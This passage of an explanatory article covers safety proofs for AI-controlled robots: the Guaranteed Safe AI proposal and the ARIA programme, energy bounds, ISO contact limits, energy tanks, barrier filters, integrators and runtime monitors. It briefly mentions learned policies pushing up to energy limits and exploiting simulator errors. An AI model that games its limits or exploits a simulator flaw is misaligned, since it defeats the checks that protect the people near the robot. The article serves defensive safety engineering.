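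They also recommend adding a hand-written repulsion term between atoms that come too close. This should remove the most obvious false minima, but it doesn't remove all of them. MACE-MP-0b3 already has such a term, and it is one of the models in which Cărare and colleagues found unphysical molecules.

Training a model for the specific task can also make a search more reliable. *Multi-fidelity Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Charged Point Defects* (2026) examines defects in crystals, such as a missing atom. General-purpose models often missed the most stable arrangement of atoms around a defect. Their position errors were typically 0.2 to 0.4 Å, and an error above 0.1 Å is too large to identify the structure reliably. Two of these models seemed to succeed for one electric charge each, but only because their errors cancelled. Models trained on the defects themselves found the right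 arrangement to within 0.05 Å.

### Checking the winners

The most dependable check is to recalculate the search's best results with DFT, because this doesn't rely on the learned model at all. Letting a structure relax fully in DFT is expensive, so Liu and colleagues devised a cheaper first test. They move the atoms a tiny distance h in the direction u in which the model predicts an instability, then the same distance the other way, and calculate the forces F₊ and F₋ at the two positions. The curvature is

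k = −(F₊ − F₋) · u / 2h

If k is positive, the real energy rises in that direction and the predicted instability is false. This test was run on 18 new crystals, with h set to 0.01 Å. The networks predicted 12 instabilities, of which nine were false and three were real. The six directions they predicted to be stable were stable. The test took 36 DFT calculations, compared with the 780 needed to compute the curvature in every direction.

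The shortcut can also lead researchers to discard a real discovery. In one case, the test correctly showed that the energy rose at first, but a larger displacement in the same direction led to a different minimum that also existed in DFT. Liu and colleagues therefore advise relaxing the displaced structure in DFT before rejecting it.

DFT is itself an approximation, and searches that use its faster versions can miss stable structures too. The study of crystal defects combined many results from a faster version of DFT with a smaller number of more accurate ones. Searches with the resulting model found lowest-energy arrangements that searches using only the less accurate method had missed.

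## Proving a robot safe from an energy bound

Testing a simulator and rechecking an optimizer's best results can reveal exploits, but they can't show that none remain. A mathematical proof could rule out a whole class of failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of safety-critical AI systems should supply such a guarantee, and describes three components for producing it.

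The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. For a robot arm, the world model might be its equations of motion, and the specification might be that the arm never touches a person at more than 0.2 metres per second. The AI that controls the arm can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can show that its actions are safe.

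Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, just above having no model. Models at level 4 have been formally verified as "sound abstractions" of the laws of physics, meaning they leave out detail but still allow for everything the real system can do. An ordinary physics simulator isn't sound, because it computes a single motion that is slightly wrong. A model that predicts only that a robot's energy will stay below 11 joules is sound if the claim is true, although it leaves out almost everything else.

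### The programme and its critics

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this proposal since 2024, with a budget of £59 million according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The focus has moved away from robots and other physical machines. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains that ARIA cancelled a plan to develop specialized AI for the work because general AI models had improved faster than expected. ARIA also widened its toolkit beyond the control of physical systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

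The current director confirmed the change in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme is starting with cybersecurity, with the hope of extending to physical systems as the tools mature. Possible applications include robots that work near people. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

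Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that a proof about a physical machine covers at best a rough approximation of it. Its example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs wouldn't make the landing software fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. The essay adds that even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool, objects that a world model only replaces one problem with another, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

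Steve Omohundro, who has proposed similar proofs, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physicists already have complete laws for everyday conditions and that engineers can design machines to be easy to verify. Another commenter answered that nobody can derive most engineering models from those laws. Engineers rely on measurements and build in large margins to suppress effects they can't model.

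Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too chaotic to model. They respond that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. For example, they suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A proof that covers n steps then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound weakens quickly if the steps are short. With 1-millisecond steps and an error probability of one in a million per step, the bound for an hour of operation is only about 3%.

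### What an energy bound can prove

An energy bound avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't require predicting the motion. Suppose a robot's energy can never exceed E, and every way out of a safe region passes through positions where the potential energy alone is more than E. Kinetic energy is never negative, so the robot can't reach any of those positions. It moves continuously and can't skip them, so it never leaves the region.

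The argument also works for a chaotic system, such as a double pendulum with two weightless half-metre arms and a 1-kilogram weight at the end of each. Turning either arm upside down takes at least 9.8 joules, the energy needed to raise the lower arm while the upper one hangs straight down. If the pendulum starts with less energy than that above its resting state, neither arm will ever swing over the top, even if nobody can predict where the arms will be a minute later. The proof needs only the starting energy, so it largely avoids the objection about unmeasurable starting conditions.

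An energy bound also limits speed. If the potential energy is never negative, the kinetic energy can't exceed the energy bound E, so a body of mass m can't move faster than √(2E/m). For a frictionless 2-kilogram body with 10 joules of energy in a harmonic well (the potential energy of a spring), the limit is √10, or about 3.16, metres per second. If the well's natural frequency ω is 10 radians per second, the spring's stiffness is 200 newtons per metre, and the body can't move more than about 31.6 centimetres from the centre.

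Symplectic Euler with a step of 0.01 seconds has hω = 0.1, so the simulated energy can grow by a factor of up to 1.105. The limits rise to 11.05 joules, 3.32 metres per second and 33.2 centimetres. A direct calculation from the quantity that the integrator conserves gives a slightly lower speed limit of 3.24 metres per second. The simulated body therefore also cannot reach a fence 35 centimetres from the centre, which would take 12.25 joules. Explicit Euler multiplies the energy by 1.01 at every step, so its simulated body would have enough energy to reach the fence after 21 steps, or 0.21 seconds.

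The strongest case for using an energy-conserving integrator in a safety proof is that the guarantee covers every starting state with 10 joules or less, including any an optimizer might choose, and doesn't weaken with time.

### Energy limits that robots already obey

Rules for robots that work alongside people already use energy to set safe speeds. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, lists the force that each part of the body can tolerate. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the speed limit step by step and reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for robot installations, adopted the specification's contact methods unchanged.

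The derivation treats the robot as a mass m_R, the body part as a mass m_H, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. When the spring is fully compressed, both masses are moving at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed, and the kinetic energy that has disappeared by then is in the spring:

½ · m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H) · v² = F²/2k

Here v is the impact speed and F is the largest force during the impact. Setting F to the largest tolerable force gives the highest permitted speed.

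For the skull and forehead, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a maximum force of 130 newtons, a stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 4.4 kilograms. A spring of that stiffness stores only 0.056 joules when compressed with that force. A free 2-kilogram body may therefore hit the forehead at up to 0.29 metres per second, when it has 0.08 joules of kinetic energy. If the head can't move back because it is against a wall, the limit falls to 0.24 metres per second. The body in the well, with its 10 joules, could hit a person at about eleven times the 0.29 metres per second limit, so a correct proof that its energy never exceeds 10 joules would not show that it is safe.

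The permitted speed depends heavily on other assumptions in the model. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm. The first column is based on the arm's effective mass in each position and direction, the second is based on the fixed mass that ISO suggests, and the third is for the case where the body part might be trapped.

| Body part | Average limit (m/s) | With ISO's fixed mass (m/s) | If possibly trapped (m/s) |
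|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Chest | 1.55 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 | 1.99 | 0.57 |

These choices change the limit by 10 to 74%, while the allowance for symplectic Euler changes the speed by only 5%. For this rule, an engineer would usually gain more from a better estimate of the arm's mass than from a better integrator.

One way engineers enforce energy limits is with an energy tank, a variable in the controller's software that tracks how much energy the controller may still add to the robot. Once the tank is empty, the controller can't add any more. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) applies this method to the contact limit. Tanks also work with learned controllers. Zanella and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning agent that learned to complete its task within a tank's energy limit, and this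 approach can also enforce the limit during training.

A tank makes the controller passive, which roughly means that it can't release more energy than it started with plus what it has received. Zanella and colleagues warn that people often mistake passivity for safety. A controller with an enormous tank is passive, but it can release a dangerous amount of energy in an instant.

A control barrier function limits the robot more gradually. This is a formula for the remaining safety margin, and a filter adjusts the controller's commands so that the margin never falls below zero. If the margin is the energy limit E minus the kinetic energy K, the usual condition is that the motors' power P satisfies

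P ≤ γ(E − K)

when only the motors do work. The constant γ sets how quickly the robot may use up the margin. With a limit of 10 joules and γ = 5 per second, the motors may add 50 watts to a robot at rest, 10 watts at 8 joules and nothing at 10 joules. *The effect of control barrier functions on energy transfers* (2024) shows in simulation that such a filter acts purely as a damper. *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested one on real hardware and points out that it needs no information about the controller it restricts.

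*Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that neural networks with billions of parameters are far too large for existing verification tools. A filter between the network and the motors makes a proof much easier, because the verifier can ignore the network and examine only the filter and the robot's mechanics.

### Motors and other sources of energy

Once a robot has motors, its energy is no longer fixed. The bound becomes

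H(t) ≤ H(0) + W(t)

where W(t) is the most work that the motors could have done by time t. For the 2-kilogram body, a motor that can deliver 20 watts raises the limit from 10 to 30 joules after one second, which allows 5.5 metres per second. After a minute, the limit is 1,210 joules and 35 metres per second. The bound is still true, but it soon stops being useful unless something else limits the total work.

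That limit must hold for every policy, including one trained to get as close to the limit as possible, so measuring how much work a policy did in a thousand test runs isn't enough. A tank or barrier filter can impose the limit whatever actions the policy outputs, but only if it accounts for energy correctly. For example, it must count the work done by moving the target of a spring-like controller. If the body is at rest at the target and the controller suddenly moves the target by 30 centimetres, the spring gains 9 joules before the body moves.

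The simulator must also account for energy exactly. The inequality fails under symplectic Euler, as in the adjustable-spring example, but it holds, apart from small numerical errors, with the discrete-gradient methods of Kinon and colleagues.

A person can also add energy to a robot by pushing it. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau, 2026) describes a controller that pulls each joint towards a target like a damped spring and continuously calculates the robot's energy. As the energy approaches a limit, the controller softens the springs. With softening alone, the robot would barely resist a push and a person could accelerate it past the limit, so the controller also adds damping when the kinetic energy gets high. Stiffer springs would resist the push too, but they would store the person's energy and push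 back.

The team tested the controller on the humanoid robot TALOS, in simulation and on the real machine, and it limited the energy as intended. Their stability proof assumes the target position stays fixed. A strong enough push could still raise the robot's energy above the limit, so a safety proof would also need to assume a maximum for the work people can do on the robot.

### Low energy in the wrong place

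An energy bound restricts the robot to a sublevel set, the set of all states with at most that much energy, but doesn't determine where in that set the robot is. The body in the well may be at the centre, moving at 3.16 metres per second, or at rest 31.6 centimetres away. The bound therefore can't prove that the body will stay clear of the centre while someone's hand is there, or that it will arrive in time to catch something. Those claims depend on the body's motion, which an integrator can compute wrongly even if it conserves energy exactly.

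Often there is no potential-energy well to confine the robot. On a level floor, every position has the same potential energy, so a robot needs no extra energy to leave a region. A 2-kilogram robot with 0.01 joules of kinetic energy can roll at 0.1 metres per second, and without friction it would cross a 10-metre room in 100 seconds. A robot arm whose motors cancel its weight has no well either. In these cases, the energy bound limits how hard the robot can hit something, but not what it can reach.

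Engineers can make up for this by making the energy limit depend on the robot's position. Singletary, Kolathaya and Ames (2020), in *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems*, add kinetic energy to barrier functions that keep a robot away from obstacles. In a simple version, the robot's kinetic energy may not exceed 50 joules per metre of distance from the obstacle, so it may have 10 joules at 20 centimetres, 1 joule at 2 centimetres and none at the obstacle. The robot may need to brake with a force of up to 50 newtons to stay within this limit, so the proof must also show that its motors are strong enough. Singletary and colleagues demonstrated their method in simulation, on a six-jointed arm and on a cart balancing a pole.

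Some harm takes very little energy. Zanella and colleagues note that an amount of energy that is harmless from a foam ball can cause sharp pain from a needle. A robot can also press the wrong button with a few hundredths of a joule. For these hazards, the specification needs to cover pressure, position or the consequences of an action.

A specification that varies with the situation also relies on the robot's sensors. The higher speed limit for the chest is useful only if the robot can tell that it won't hit the face. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, notes that in open environments, systems often have only an incomplete connection between their sensor readings and concepts like these. If the robot can't tell which body part it might hit, it has to obey the limit for the face everywhere. By Zanella and colleagues' calculation,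 it must then approach a hand at no more than 7% of the speed that would otherwise be safe, even if nothing can trap the hand.

### When the integrator matters

If the world model consists of continuous equations that conserve energy, the verifier can prove the bound without simulating anything. In a Hamiltonian system, the energy changes due to q and p cancel:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

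With friction and motors, the right-hand side becomes the motors' power minus the losses. The verifier then has to check only that every exit requires more energy than is available, which depends on the potential energy and involves no time steps. The proof for the body in the well gives 3.16 metres per second. The higher figure, 3.32, comes from reasoning about the simulator instead of the body.

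The integrator matters if the verifier uses simulated runs as evidence. An integrator that adds energy can make a safe robot appear to escape, and one that removes energy can hide a real escape. The integrator also matters if the world model is a program that computes one step at a time, as a learned simulator often is. The verifier then has to prove that no step increases the energy by more than the work done. A discrete-gradient rule gives this bound directly.

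Even then, the argument about exits needs an extra condition, because a simulated body can jump over a thin barrier between two steps. The energy bound also limits how far the body can move in one step. At 3.16 metres per second and 0.01 seconds per step, the discrete-gradient rule moves the body by at most 3.2 centimetres. If the zone that takes more than 10 joules to reach is everywhere thicker than that, the body can't land in it or jump across it.

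A symplectic integrator makes the proof harder. For the spring, we know exactly how far the energy can vary. For most systems, the long-time theorem only bounds the error by Ch² plus a tiny drift, where h is the time step, and the constants are rarely explicit. With h = 0.001 and energy in joules, Ch² is a thousandth of a joule if C is 1,000 and 100 joules if C is 100 million. The theorem still shows how the error shrinks with the step, but a safety proof requires a numerical value for the bound.

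*Energy-preserving Variational Integrators for Forced Lagrangian Systems* notes that the size of the energy error also depends on the system's state. A bound on the error therefore holds only while the motion stays in a given region, which is also what the proof has to show. The verifier can avoid circular reasoning by calculating the bound's constants for a slightly larger region. If the energy error in the larger region is too small to carry the state to its edge, and no single step can jump past that edge, there can be no first step at which the state leaves.

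### Enclosing the true motion

Validated integration gives the missing numbers by computing a set of states guaranteed to contain the true one. The program stores each quantity as an interval and rounds its endpoints outward, so rounding errors can't push the true value outside. The method also answers the complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs about exact real numbers don't apply to the rounded numbers in a computer.

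The program starts each step by guessing a range for the position and a range for the velocity, then checks the guess. Suppose the body in the well is at rest 10 centimetres from the centre. The program guesses that for the next 0.01 seconds, its position will stay between 9.8 and 10.1 centimetres and its velocity between −0.11 and +0.01 metres per second. At those velocities, the position can fall by at most 0.11 centimetres or rise by at most 0.01. At those positions, the spring can change the velocity by at most 0.101 metres per second, towards the centre. Both results lie inside the guessed ranges, so a standard theorem guarantees that the true motion does too. The program then uses these rough ranges to limit the error of a more accurate formula, which gives much narrower ranges for the end of the step.

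The boxes tend to grow. For a spring, each step turns the box slightly, and the program must draw a new upright box around the tilted one. At hω = 0.1, this makes each side about 9.5% longer per step. After one full swing, a box that started 1 millimetre wide is about 30 centimetres wide, nearly the whole distance the body can move from the centre. Smaller steps increase the total growth over a swing. Better programs turn the box along with the motion, which removes most of the growth for a spring.

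In a chaotic system, no method can keep the box small, because the true motions that start inside it spread apart. With an energy bound, the program can discard any part of the box that has more energy than the bound allows, so the box can never grow beyond the sublevel set. Validated integration can show where the system is for a short time, and the energy bound still limits where it can go after that.

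### The model's energy and the robot's

These proofs all concern the energy in the model. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish guarantees about a model from guarantees about the real system and define assumptions as the link between them. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on controlling and verifying physical systems. Assumptions about the model were the most common. The papers often left their assumptions about sensors vague and rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks.

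A margin can allow for errors in the model. Suppose the model's energy is always within δ of the true energy, which the real system conserves. If the model gives a starting energy of E, the true energy never exceeds E + δ, so the model's energy for the robot's real state never exceeds E + 2δ. For the body in the well, an error of up to 0.5 joules raises the limit from 10 to 11 joules. If the mass is correct and the model's potential energy is never negative, the speed limit becomes 3.32 metres per second, about the same as with the allowance for symplectic Euler. The margin doesn't grow with time, even if the predicted path soon becomes completely wrong.

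δ is hard to find. It has to cover the worst error anywhere the robot could go, and a low average error in tests is weak evidence that the worst error is small. A learned energy function can be accurate almost everywhere and still have an enormous δ because it is badly wrong in one small region. A margin for error in the energy function also doesn't cover an energy source the model leaves out, such as a compressed spring in an object the robot picks up. Unmodelled friction is less of a problem, because it only removes energy.

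Measuring the real robot's energy while it runs can catch some of these errors. Dalrymple and colleagues say the important parts of a world model should be checkable during operation, and Ammann includes such monitoring in ARIA's plans. One arrangement she lists combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller under a single certificate.

However, a robot normally calculates its energy from its measured speed and an assumed mass. If the 2-kilogram body picks up an unexpected 3-kilogram load, the program will calculate 10 joules at 3.16 metres per second when the true figure is 25. The monitor can also react too late. A 200-watt motor can add 0.2 joules between two checks a millisecond apart, which is more than three times what the forehead can safely absorb. The proof therefore also needs a limit on the motor's power, or an alarm level low enough to allow for the delay.

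*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) suggests building limits on speed, force and reach into the hardware, so that they hold whatever the software does. The proposal is still conceptual, but simple versions already exist in ordinary engineering, such as a weaker motor, a lighter arm or a solid stop. A weaker motor limits the work any policy can do, including one that exploits an error in the simulator. The proof would then rely on a measurement of the motor, which an engineer can repeat on the real machine.
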